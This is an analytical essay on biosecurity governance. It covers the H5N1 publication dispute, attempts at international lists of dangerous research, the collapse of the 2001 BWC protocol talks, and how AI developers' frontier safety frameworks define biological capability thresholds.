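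Between December and March, Fouchier's revised paper made clear that the airborne virus had not killed the ferrets, as CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that Kawaoka thought a better understanding of the public health benefits had influenced the board. New information from the field supported his view, because it suggested that knowing about particular mutations could improve surveillance. Board members also worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to withhold useful findings.

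NSABB's stated standard also seems to have changed. In January its members had compared harms with benefits and found the harms greater. In March the board strongly supported unrestricted communication unless the information posed a significant near-term risk through direct misuse, or a risk so great that no benefit could justify it. Under the March wording, doubtful cases would be published. This judgement about who should bear the burden of proof could not have come from ferret experiments.

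Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH in April that its staff had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred" (CIDRAP News, *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*). He thought the speakers were mostly experts who did this kind of research and had an interest in the result (Scientific American, *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*). Amy Patterson, an NIH official, rejected the charge point by point, replying that he had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012).

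Osterholm had identified a problem that is hard to avoid, since the people who know most about the benefits of a line of research are often those who do it. The exchange does not establish that anyone meant to steer the vote. The same complaint came up a few years later about a $1 million government-funded study of the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. Harris reports that 80 per cent of the scientists interviewed about benefits either did such research or represented agencies that funded it. Delphi rounds would not have solved this. Their anonymity stops members from deferring to one another, but whoever chooses the panel still strongly influences its middle answer.

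### Attempts at an international standard

The NSABB could advise only the US government, although one of the papers came from the Netherlands. Five years earlier, the University of Maryland group had proposed a worldwide system to review such experiments before they began. Scientists and laboratories doing relevant work would need licences, and independent reviewers would examine each project. A local committee would handle work that might make a harmless agent dangerous. A national body would handle most risky work on recognised threats. An international body would have to approve anything that could endanger a sizeable share of humanity.

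Steinbruner and colleagues wanted to define danger by what an agent does instead of by its name. They imagined a chart of transmissibility against virulence, divided into bands of increasing danger. Each experiment would be an arrow on the chart, and if it might move an agent into a higher band, that band's stricter rules would apply. This combines an agent list with an activity list. But the group acknowledged that the literature held no generally agreed figures for plotting even the best-known pathogens, and that predicting how far an experiment would move an agent would be harder still.

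For practical use, the group therefore wrote an illustrative table of activities, relying on the US select agent list it had just criticised. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, Harris (2008) presented the results to a BWC meeting in Geneva. The group reviewed journals published between 2000 and mid-2005 and estimated that the system would have affected fewer than 1 per cent of US publications on bacteria, viruses and prions (infectious proteins). It would have covered 2,574 American researchers, of whom 2,119 would have needed only local review.

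Less reassuringly, the estimate put 185 researchers solely under the international body and 133 solely under the national one, though the international body was meant to handle only a very small number of extreme cases. The table is probably part of the reason, because it gave the international body any work that made a listed agent resistant to vaccines or antibiotics, even if the agent, like anthrax, does not spread between people. The table thus went back to classifying work by the agent's name instead of by its danger to humanity, as intended.

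The group's best precedent was the oversight of smallpox research. The WHO has overseen all research on the live virus, which only one American and one Russian laboratory may hold. Steinbruner and colleagues knew of no scientist in either country who had violated the WHO's recommendations since the research programme began in 1999, even though the recommendations were not legally binding. But when the WHO's scientific advisers reached a consensus in 2004 to allow newer techniques, governments objected at the World Health Assembly the next year and banned one group of proposed studies.

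The Maryland group said it could not be confident that experts would agree on which activities belonged at which level. Harris suggested smaller steps in the meantime, such as training scientists, adding dual-use review to national safety rules and aligning standards among like-minded countries.

In June 2018 the US National Academies and several partners held a workshop in Zagreb on "advancing global consensus" about research oversight, attended by more than 70 people from 30 countries. According to *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018), the chair, Sue Meek, asked participants to think more broadly than the US policy of the time and argued that no one system would suit every country. Another speaker, Alta Charo, said that no international institution had both the mandate and the capacity to oversee dual-use biotechnology. The published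 record contains the views of individuals, and nobody asked the participants to endorse a common list.

The workshop did show why a shared list would have different effects in different countries. According to the National Academies' *The Current Governance Landscape* (2018), only a limited number of countries referred to dual use, meaning research that people could misuse, in their rules for the life sciences. Most relied on existing controls on pathogens, genetically modified organisms and exports, and some dealt with the subject under laboratory safety or bioethics. An activity on the list might therefore be treated as a criminal offence in one country but only be covered in training in another.

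In September 2022 the WHO published a global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. It sets out values and principles, describes tools such as laws, funding conditions and education, and gives checklists to governments, funders, publishers and others. It does not list agents or experiments that countries should control. Its reason is much the same as Meek's, that no single approach fits all circumstances and each country should adapt the guidance to its own needs. This makes the framework easy to accept, but it also allows two governments to follow it and treat the same experiment differently.

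### Would a precise list help an attacker?

Some experts oppose detailed lists even where agreement is possible, because they regard the list itself as an information hazard. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some people who want to cause harm do not know which of many possible projects are worth attempting.
2. A precise list by respected experts would tell them.
3. They could not easily get the same advice elsewhere.
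4. A vague list would not help them, but it would not tell an honest scientist or an inspector what to do either.

If all four are true, experts cannot make a list more useful to honest readers without also making it more useful to dangerous ones.

A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, which a journalist later found on an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, is some evidence for the first premise. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. But general public alarm had caught his attention, not a technical list, so the memo also counts against part of the fourth premise, since vague warnings can guide people too.

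The third premise is weak for agents that are already notorious. Historians have written about past weapons programmes, and the Australia Group has published its lists for decades without revealing much that a determined reader could not find. The premise is stronger for new findings. For example, a ranked list of weaknesses in DNA screening would save an attacker a lot of searching, even if every item on it had already been published.

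The fourth premise is right that rules need precision. Steinbruner and colleagues insisted that governments cannot impose legal duties without defining them exactly. But a list can define an outcome precisely without explaining how to produce it. The Fink committee published its seven classes of experiment on this basis, and the NSABB tried something similar in December 2011. This approach reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it, since anyone who read that H5N1 could adapt to mammals learned that such a project might succeed. The board accepted that risk because health officials needed the warning.

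Another reply is to publish the categories and share the details only with people who need them. The Geneva participants rejected this for the two flu papers, mainly because they had no time to build a system for so many laboratories. Restricted sharing is easier in a small group whose members already know one another, such as the large DNA manufacturers. But outsiders cannot correct entries they are not allowed to read. A government also could not fairly punish a scientist for breaking a rule she had never seen, so restricted details suit a screening database or a set of test questions better than a criminal law.

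### Lists of dangerous capabilities in AI models

Experts have recently begun to apply these methods to AI. In May 2025, a paper by Jassi Pannu and colleagues in *PLOS Computational Biology* discussed capabilities of concern in AI models trained on biological data. Drawing on earlier work on dual-use research, it argued that developers should give priority to abilities that could enable very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and test for them before releasing a model. The paper made a reasoned proposal and did not survey other experts, so it does not show how many would choose the same capabilities. Giving priority to large-scale harm is also partly a value judgement, since someone more worried about frequent small attacks could accept all of the biology and rank the capabilities differently.

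Two months earlier, a National Academies committee had tried to reach a consensus on the facts and concluded that no available AI tool could design a wholly new virus. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Their work did not show that the committee had been wrong, because they had started from a known virus and the results posed no threat to people. But a list of what AI cannot do may need revising within months, whereas the committees that wrote agent lists could expect most entries to last for years.

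In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With compulsory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on models, it fell back to 0.4 per cent.

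Nobody can check such small probabilities against past events, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures. Most of the experts also expected AI to reach that level on the test only after 2030, but the institute and the test's developers found that a model released in April 2025 had apparently reached it already. The experts may have badly misjudged when the capability would arrive but still been right about what it would mean.

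In September 2025, researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published ratings of 57 specialised biological AI tools and put 13 of them in the group that most urgently needed attention. Like a list of named pathogens, a list of named tools is easy to use because it is specific, but for the same reason it will miss tools released later.

These exercises cannot simply be combined into one list, because some assess abilities and others assess probabilities or products. Even a panel that agreed on all three would not have set a threshold. If it accepted that a capability raises the yearly risk from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, it would still have to decide whether the medical research the same model makes possible is worth the added risk.

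## Why states have not agreed on a shared list

Experts may disagree about whether to list a virus because they weigh its dangers differently. Governments also have to consider whether listing it will lead to foreigners visiting their laboratories, which exports they may refuse, and what a rival might do without consequences. Diplomats and scholars have offered six main explanations for the lack of agreement: the dual-use nature of biology, the demands of verification, unequal access to technology, the risk of weakening the existing ban, the pace of science, and politics.

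All six obstacles sound plausible, but they can be tested against cases where governments faced similar difficulties. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists, and nearly every country has joined it. An obstacle that was also present in those talks cannot have been enough by itself to prevent a biological list. The members of the Australia Group agree on lists of pathogens for export control and keep them up to date. Rules on risky research, by contrast, differ from country to country, even though they involve no foreign inspectors.

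### Dual use and inspection

Peaceful and hostile work in biology can look the same, and a list can name organisms or experiments but not the intention behind them. One argument is that no list can therefore separate the two, so states have nothing useful to agree on.

But a list can specify what governments should report without separating peaceful from hostile uses, and leave the question of purpose to Article I. Many chemicals also have both kinds of use, and negotiators still agreed on schedules. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Donald Mahley, the American ambassador who rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, said that dual use had been a central question in the chemical talks but was a greater problem in biology. His main argument was about what inspectors could do.

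Mahley explained that the ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive and can be made economically in only a few places, so the plants are recognisable. Governments can declare all of them, inspectors can visit each one regularly, and any undeclared plant is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant facilities in the United States in the thousands or tens of thousands, and said that it kept changing.

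Before the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors for the chemical weapons treaty carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, according to James Revill of the UN's disarmament research institute, in Lele's collection *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025). At that rate, they would need more than 40 years to visit 10,000 American facilities once. The BWC's secretariat has four staff and a budget of $2.1 million a year.

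An agent list would reduce the number of facilities to a manageable size, but a government that wanted to cheat could then work in places the list left out. A wider list would leave fewer of those places but expose more legitimate secrets. Mahley said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme any participant had described, and that declarations about biodefence and work with listed agents did not protect it sufficiently. He also worried about companies, because a visitor who learns a plant's capacity can estimate the size of its market, and the equipment layout may reveal how the company keeps its costs down.

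Other governments with secrets to protect disagreed. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Pearson, 2001) reported that Australia thought the draft protocol let states protect sensitive information by controlling what visitors saw. The European Union, speaking for 28 countries including its associates, did not accept that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment, strongly favoured the protocol, but the statements he recorded came from governments that would themselves have had to admit visitors.

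The two sides also judged the draft by different standards. Pearson led a project at the University of Bradford to support the negotiators. His group thought the protocol was meant to build confidence gradually by making more information available, and that it did not have to catch every violator. *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024), written by two Bradford scholars, endorses that view. Mahley thought the protocol would not even build confidence. Practice visits to defence laboratories and factories could have provided some evidence about whether it would, and the editors of the bulletin that carried Pearson's report proposed a programme of such visits after the talks collapsed.

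Verification therefore explains the American refusal better than it explains the worldwide failure to agree on a list. The explanation fits the Australia Group, whose members agree on lists without having to open their laboratories to one another. It fits research rules less well, because a government could adopt another country's list of risky experiments without admitting inspectors, yet most have not.

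### Fairness and the promise of Article X

Article III of the BWC prohibits states from helping anyone to acquire biological weapons. Article X commits them to facilitate "the fullest possible" exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and to avoid hampering peaceful work when they apply the treaty. If a government cites Article III to refuse to export a listed pathogen, the buyer can therefore cite Article X to object.

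A 1971 proposal from the Soviet Union and its allies introduced the promise of cooperation into the draft treaty. According to *BWC Article X* (2025), a study not yet peer-reviewed, the wording largely followed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and met little opposition. The promise gave countries that had never considered biological weapons a reason to join. As developing countries gained influence, they increasingly read it as an obligation on richer members to help them build their own capacity in biology.

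They complain that they kept their side of the bargain and the richer states did not. Most of them have no say in the Australia Group's lists or in an exporter's decision to refuse a licence. A list in a treaty might give such refusals more authority without giving the buyer a way to appeal. Cuba, Iran and Venezuela also argue that sanctions and embargoes keep out medical supplies and damage their public health. The accused governments reply that they provide a great deal of assistance and do not restrict legitimate trade.

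During the protocol talks, China, India, Iran and Pakistan led an effort to replace national discretion over exports with common rules. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) describes how their system would have worked. An exporting state would have had to grant a licence if the receiving state promised to use the goods peacefully. If the exporting state had doubts, the two governments would consult. A state that failed to obtain the goods could appeal to a panel of independent experts, whose majority decision would bind both sides. Existing groups such as the Australia Group would have had to disband.

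Kenneth Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thought this would have created a "proliferator's paradise". To defend a refusal, the exporter would have had to show the panel that the buyer was breaking the BWC, which could have meant revealing secret intelligence and how it was obtained. An exporter that kept quiet would probably have lost the case and had to ship the goods. His objection is serious, because governments often refuse exports on evidence well short of proof. But he was objecting to this method of appeal, and a less demanding review might have dealt with part of the complaint.

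The chemical treaty shows that states can agree on lists despite the same dispute, but it may also have made the dispute worse. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, who negotiated for India between 1997 and 2000, writes in Lele's collection that India regretted accepting spoken assurances about fair trade in chemicals and was determined to get legal commitments in the biological talks. India later joined the Australia Group because the failed talks had brought it no benefits and its industry needed access. Iran could not easily do the same because joining requires every member's approval.

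Fairness therefore explains well why a treaty that combined lists with promises about trade was hard to conclude, but it explains less well why there is no list of any kind. The four countries objected to how exporters used lists, and blocking the protocol left the Australia Group's lists in force. No one can say how much peaceful work the controls have prevented. States have never agreed on a standard for judging compliance with Article X, and by 2025 only 12 states and the EU had reported on how they carried it out.

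The dispute has outlasted the protocol. NTI observed that at the August 2026 session of the BWC's Working Group, some states gave priority to access to materials and expertise, and others to their sovereign right to restrict transfers. There has been more movement on cooperation, where most recent proposals are for a body that would help states find partners and funds. It would not be able to judge refusals to transfer, the power that made the 1990s plans so contentious.

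### Weakening the ban or falling behind science

Another fear is that a list would erode the BWC's legal force because governments would treat it as permission for anything left off. Russia's proposals made this argument more persuasive. Ward recalls that in 1995 the Russian delegation asked for definitions of more than a dozen terms in the BWC, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". An exasperated Canadian delegate asked whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty because it did not know what the words meant.

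According to Ward, Russia also wanted to treat the draft agent list as complete, although other delegations meant it only to show what governments should declare. Russia proposed threshold quantities, below which a facility would have been presumed innocent and above which it would have been suspect. Ward believed Russia was trying to create legal "safe harbors" for a weapons programme it had never fully ended.

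Varma, whose government was not involved in this dispute, is more sympathetic to the proposal. He writes that Russia had a point when it argued that a ban based on purpose was poorly suited to detailed verification. India was flexible about thresholds. Russia raised the matter again in a 2023 working paper, which described the wording of Article I as ambiguous and suggested starting from the lists of the 1990s.

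Whatever Russia intended, the drafters could have prevented the erosion by keeping the ban based on purpose alongside the lists, as the chemical treaty does. Even Ward says the chairman's compromise text of 2001 repeated the language of Article I where Russia had wanted new definitions. The fear of erosion is a good reason to reject a list that claims to be complete, but not to reject a list that only triggers declarations.

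In the Working Group's discussions of 2023 and 2024, some states objected that a fixed list would take a long time to negotiate and would then leave out threats that emerged later. Their concern is reasonable, but states can amend lists, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Australia Group have done.

How easily a list can be amended depends on who has to approve the change. Australia Group members generally trust one another's motives. The BWC has 189 members, including some that accuse others of violating it. In 2022, for example, Russia alleged that US-supported public-health laboratories in Ukraine were breaking the treaty, which Ukraine and the United States denied. If one such government could veto every change, a list might well become obsolete, as much because of distrust as because of the speed of science. A single government can change its own policy more freely,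 as the United States did in 2026 when it removed the list of agents from its research policy.

### Who caused the failure of 2001?

The political explanation is that some governments did not want an effective agreement and would have found a reason to reject any list. People who accept this explanation disagree about which governments these were.

Ward blames the mandate that states gave the negotiators in 1994. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance. Russia insisted on definitions and criteria as a condition of agreeing to talks, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of developing countries, insisted on Article X. Because every decision needed consensus, any side could delay the others. Some participants were also suspected violators. Ward lists Russian proposals that would have made investigations difficult, such as excluding evidence from defectors and ruling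 out inquiries into suspicious outbreaks of disease. Russian delegates also repeated the discredited claim that contaminated meat caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

Ward argues that the talks had reached an impasse before the United States withdrew. In the spring of 2001, Russia complained that the chairman's text lacked proper definitions, and Iran would agree only if the dispute over exports was settled. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds. On 4 May, a group that included China, Iran and Pakistan asked to go back to the old rolling text.

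By contrast, Pearson's report from the July session records that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states spoke in the first two days in favour of finishing the protocol on the basis of the chairman's text. Russia said it was prepared to complete an agreement that year, Iran said it was ready for give and take, and India asked for limited adjustments. Then the United States rejected both the text and the whole approach. *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) therefore treats the American decision as the error that ended the talks.

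The figure of 50 counts the states that supported finishing the work, not those that would have signed the result. Iran's offer to bargain implied that it still wanted something. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that some delegates suspected others of praising the text to "score cheap points" before the expected American rejection. The dispute that Ward thought fatal was also clearly unresolved, since Mahley quoted demands from that same week that existing export control groups dissolve once the protocol took effect.

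Ward's account has weaknesses too. He had left the delegation before the chairman's text appeared, and he had an interest in defending his government. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen 2001) reports that the spring session, which Ward likens to an approaching train wreck, ended with applause and "some sense of accomplishment". Ward also notes that in the talks on chemical weapons and nuclear tests, some governments attacked the chairman's compromise, won further concessions and then accepted a treaty. He says that the complaints of 2001 were unusually broad and intense, but governments could still have been making them to win concessions.

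The rival accounts agree that the United States failed to lead. Ward describes an American government too divided between 1995 and 2000 to do so, and a Western group split between those who wanted to copy the chemical treaty and those who wanted something much smaller. Dando and Whitby quote Mahley, who admitted in 2010 that a protocol was "never a priority objective" for senior American leaders. He wrote that officials had worked out what was wrong with other countries' proposals, but nobody made the effort to develop alternatives. Mahley and Ward had both represented the United States, so their criticism of its leadership is more convincing than the same criticism would be from a disappointed supporter of the protocol.

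American opposition was not inevitable either. Two weeks before the United States rejected the protocol, a former US disarmament ambassador named Leonard argued that completing it would improve American security despite its flaws. He spoke at the congressional hearing where Mahley presented his testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). The other delegations could in principle have continued without the United States, but Pearson says that they arrived without a plan for doing so, and Japan considered American participation essential.

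The most defensible conclusion is Varma's, that the United States took most of the public blame but the positions of other states were also major obstacles. The American rejection ended the negotiations in July 2001, so Russia, China, Iran and Pakistan never had to choose between a final text and their remaining demands. It is therefore unknown whether the negotiations would otherwise have succeeded.

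Motives are even harder to establish. Russia's history makes its resistance to investigating outbreaks look like concealment, but India was also wary of such investigations because it feared that a rival might use an unusual outbreak to make a false accusation. Russia, China and Iran also joined the chemical treaty, which provides for inspections. Positions have changed since then. In the recent Working Group, Russia and China supported routine inspections of industry, and in 2024 the United States was open to annual familiarisation visits. Biology had not become easier to inspect, so technical difficulty alone cannot explain what governments will accept.

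### How the explanations compare

| Explanation | Chemical treaty | Australia Group | National research rules | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Lists agreed despite it | Lists agreed despite it | Rules differ, but dual use is common to all | Makes lists imprecise, but does not prevent them |
| Verification | Lists agreed, with plants that are easier to identify | Lists agreed without mutual inspection | Rules differ without foreign inspection | Strong for the US rejection, weaker for other states |
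| Fairness | Lists agreed despite the complaint | Members choose whom to admit | Little direct bearing | Strong where lists affect trade |
| Legal erosion | Ban by purpose kept alongside lists | Catch-all controls cover other goods | Little direct bearing | Counts only against a list that claims to be complete |
| Ageing | Members have added agents | Members amend the lists | The US dropped its agent list | Serious where any state can veto changes |
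| Politics | Suspected violators joined | Members largely trust one another | Rules differ even between allies | Distrust and weak leadership survive; bad faith is unproven |

The strongest explanations reinforce one another. Verification was expensive and uncertain, so it needed strong political support, which the United States did not provide. The dispute over trade gave other governments a reason to hold out for better terms. Dual use, legal erosion and ageing made the drafting harder, but negotiators elsewhere have found ways around all three.

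Research rules are the least informative case, because governments have never tried to negotiate a binding worldwide list of experiments. The differences between their rules may show only that few governments saw a need for one. An exporting country benefits directly when its neighbours use the same list, because a buyer it has refused cannot simply buy from them instead. A country that reviews its own experiments gets some protection whatever its neighbours do, although a pandemic that began in a foreign laboratory could still reach it.

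The comparisons also can't separate causes that occur together. The Australia Group has no mutual inspections and its members are on good terms, so either could explain its success. The International Health Regulations help a little to separate these causes, since even bitter rivals have accepted their short list of diseases to report. Distrust therefore does not rule out a worldwide list when states only have to report what is on it. But a polio outbreak is much less sensitive than a defence laboratory's work, and governments might refuse to report that work however short the list was.

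## What AI developers' biological thresholds say

An AI developer can set a biological threshold without the agreement of any other company or government. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, using an idea introduced that year by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats together on a scale from low to critical.

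### The Seoul commitments and the frameworks that followed

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. Under the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company sets its own thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It promises not to develop or release a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The commitments were far easier to accept than an agent list in a treaty because the companies did not have to agree on what was dangerous.

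By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 described safeguards for released models, arrangements for accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Nine had capability thresholds; the exceptions were Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and nine set out when the company would test its models. Eight had conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. METR counted an element as present however strict or lax it was, so frameworks with the same elements may not be equally demanding.

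Companies also revise their frameworks often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, and the newest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a replacement was coming, but *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) still cited the April 2025 text in late October. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a July comparison of the three companies, quoted a September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

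### The parts of a threshold

A biological threshold can describe who gets help from the model, what that help is compared with, the kind of threat and how much harm could follow, but many thresholds leave out at least one of these. The table gives the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. For the other companies, it gives the wording that METR recorded in December 2025.

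| Developer and level | Who gets help | Baseline | Kind of threat | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Not stated | Existing chemical or biological weapons | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A "well-resourced team" | The best AI models of 2023 | New chemical or biological weapons | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
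| OpenAI, High | "novice" actors | "tools available in 2021" | "known biological or chemical threats" | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | "an expert", or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | A "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or a regulated or novel agent if the model works alone | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI | Chosen reference scenarios | "expected harm at severe scale" |
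| Meta, outcome 1 | "low and moderate skill actors" | Existing research and tools | Known weapons | Medium impact |
| Meta, outcome 3 | "high-skilled actors" | Existing research and tools | Weapons with new capabilities | High impact |
| Microsoft, High | An expert, or a "medium-skilled actor" | Not stated | Novel for the expert, known for the other | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Critical | An expert, or a "low-skilled actor" | Not stated | Highly dangerous and novel for the expert, known for the other | Not stated |
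| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | "other publicly available research or tools" | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Not stated |
| xAI | Any user | None | "restricted queries" in biology and chemistry | Not stated |

In AI developers' thresholds, a novice usually has some scientific training. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Microsoft distinguishes people with a scientific education from low-skilled people, and its highest level, Critical, includes helping low-skilled people with a known weapon. OpenAI's highest level does not mention low-skilled people, so OpenAI might rate a model only High when Microsoft would rate it Critical for this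 reason.

None of the companies specifies how many novices a model must be able to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that High could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, that is either 100 people or all million. The companies are just as vague about the amount of help. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include most of the large American developers, found that every threshold used a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and suggested that companies agree on what "significant" means.

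The baseline can change the result even if the model and the tests stay the same. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so OpenAI's 2021 baseline excludes modern chatbots, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline for novel weapons includes the early ones. Amazon compares a model with whatever research and tools are publicly available, so its baseline moves forward every year.

Suppose each year's best public tools make a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous year's. A company that compares its new model with current tools will find a 20 per cent improvement every time, and may never call it significant. Compared with the tools of five years earlier, the same model makes success about two and a half times as likely. The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem, but also warns that a baseline fixed to one year may become too inflexible. A company using a fixed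 baseline may have to restrict a model that adds nothing to what people can already get from a competitor. But if every company used that excuse, none would add safeguards. A fixed baseline is therefore the better trigger, and a company can also report the comparison with current tools.

A known threat is one that scientists or past weapons programmes have already identified, while a novel one has no close precedent. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specifies in its threshold how different an agent must be to count as novel, so a slightly altered version of a known organism could fall under either level. The drafters of agent lists had the same difficulty with modified organisms.

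Companies and lawmakers use similar words for very different amounts of harm. California's law on frontier AI counts a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to Covid-19, which the World Health Organization linked to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

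xAI's threshold is of a different kind. The company may release a system if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a test developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This measures how often the system refuses, not what it is able to do. A very knowledgeable model could pass by refusing reliably, while an ignorant one could fail by giving useless answers. The test is useful for checking a safeguard, but it can't tell the company whether the model needs safeguards in the first place. METR counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, a generous reading of this particular test.

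### How Anthropic changed its upper level

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for expert users more than once. In March 2025 it added a level for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that have expert teams. By April 2026 the threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors such as expert-backed teams, with potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as Covid-19.

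That month Anthropic published a document with its model Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote there that "many models already" gave such teams significant help if the wording was taken at face value. It thought this reading was too literal and did not match the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the text. It did so in May, to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

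Under the new wording, the model must be able to replace the human expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The model meets the threshold if it lets this team do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

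The revision made the threshold harder to reach by requiring the model to replace a rare specialist, where significant help was previously enough. But it also made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the required harm from far greater than that of Covid-19 to comparable with it. A model that gives moderate help to a capable team would have met the April wording, read literally, but does not meet the current wording.

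A sceptic could say that Anthropic changed its threshold because its models had reached it. The company's explanation is also plausible, since a good textbook gives an expert significant help. The new text is more precise about the team, the baseline and the harm, which makes later changes easier to notice. The change also shows how quickly one company can revise a threshold, compared with the slow listing of neosaxitoxin.

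### Thresholds based on capability and on outcome

Thresholds also differ in whether they depend on what a model can do or on the harm that would follow. A capability-based threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice create a known threat. An outcome-based threshold starts from a harmful result and depends on how much the model adds to its likelihood or scale. OpenAI's levels are mainly capability-based. Google DeepMind's current level is outcome-based because it depends on additional expected harm, and Meta builds its thresholds around scenarios that end in catastrophe.

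Google DeepMind used to word its level differently. In the version the Frontier Model Forum recorded in May 2025, a model reached the level if it significantly assisted a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, leading to a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. By September, the company had replaced the mention of protocols with expected harm in reference scenarios.

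Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. They gave no numbers for biology because there was too little evidence. The invented figures below show how the two kinds of threshold can give different results. They divide success into two steps, making an agent and then causing mass harm with it.

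| | Attempts a year | Chance of making the agent | Chance of then causing mass harm | Deaths if that happens | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Model A | 10 | 10 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Model B | 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 15 |

Suppose the capability threshold is a fivefold increase in a novice's chance of making the agent, and the outcome threshold is ten additional expected deaths a year. Model A makes a novice ten times as likely to make the agent, so it meets the capability threshold. But few people try, and most who make the agent still fail to cause mass harm, so the model adds only 0.9 expected deaths a year and does not meet the outcome threshold. Model B increases a novice's chance by only half, so it does not meet the capability threshold. But it is free and makes the project look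 feasible, so many more people try. As a result, it adds 14.9 expected deaths a year and meets the outcome threshold.

No published evaluation appears to have measured one model against both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's biological thresholds. In the nearest real example, which concerns cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues argue that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's level. OpenAI's level describes what the model can automate, while Google DeepMind's requires additional harm on a severe scale.

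A capability is easier to test than expected harm, because evaluators can observe whether people complete a task with the model's help. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about, but nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack, and that number alone can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred. A company that uses an outcome-based threshold will still rely heavily on capability tests and then add assumptions about attackers. These assumptions need to be public, because otherwise a company can stay below its threshold by assuming that few people will attempt an attack.

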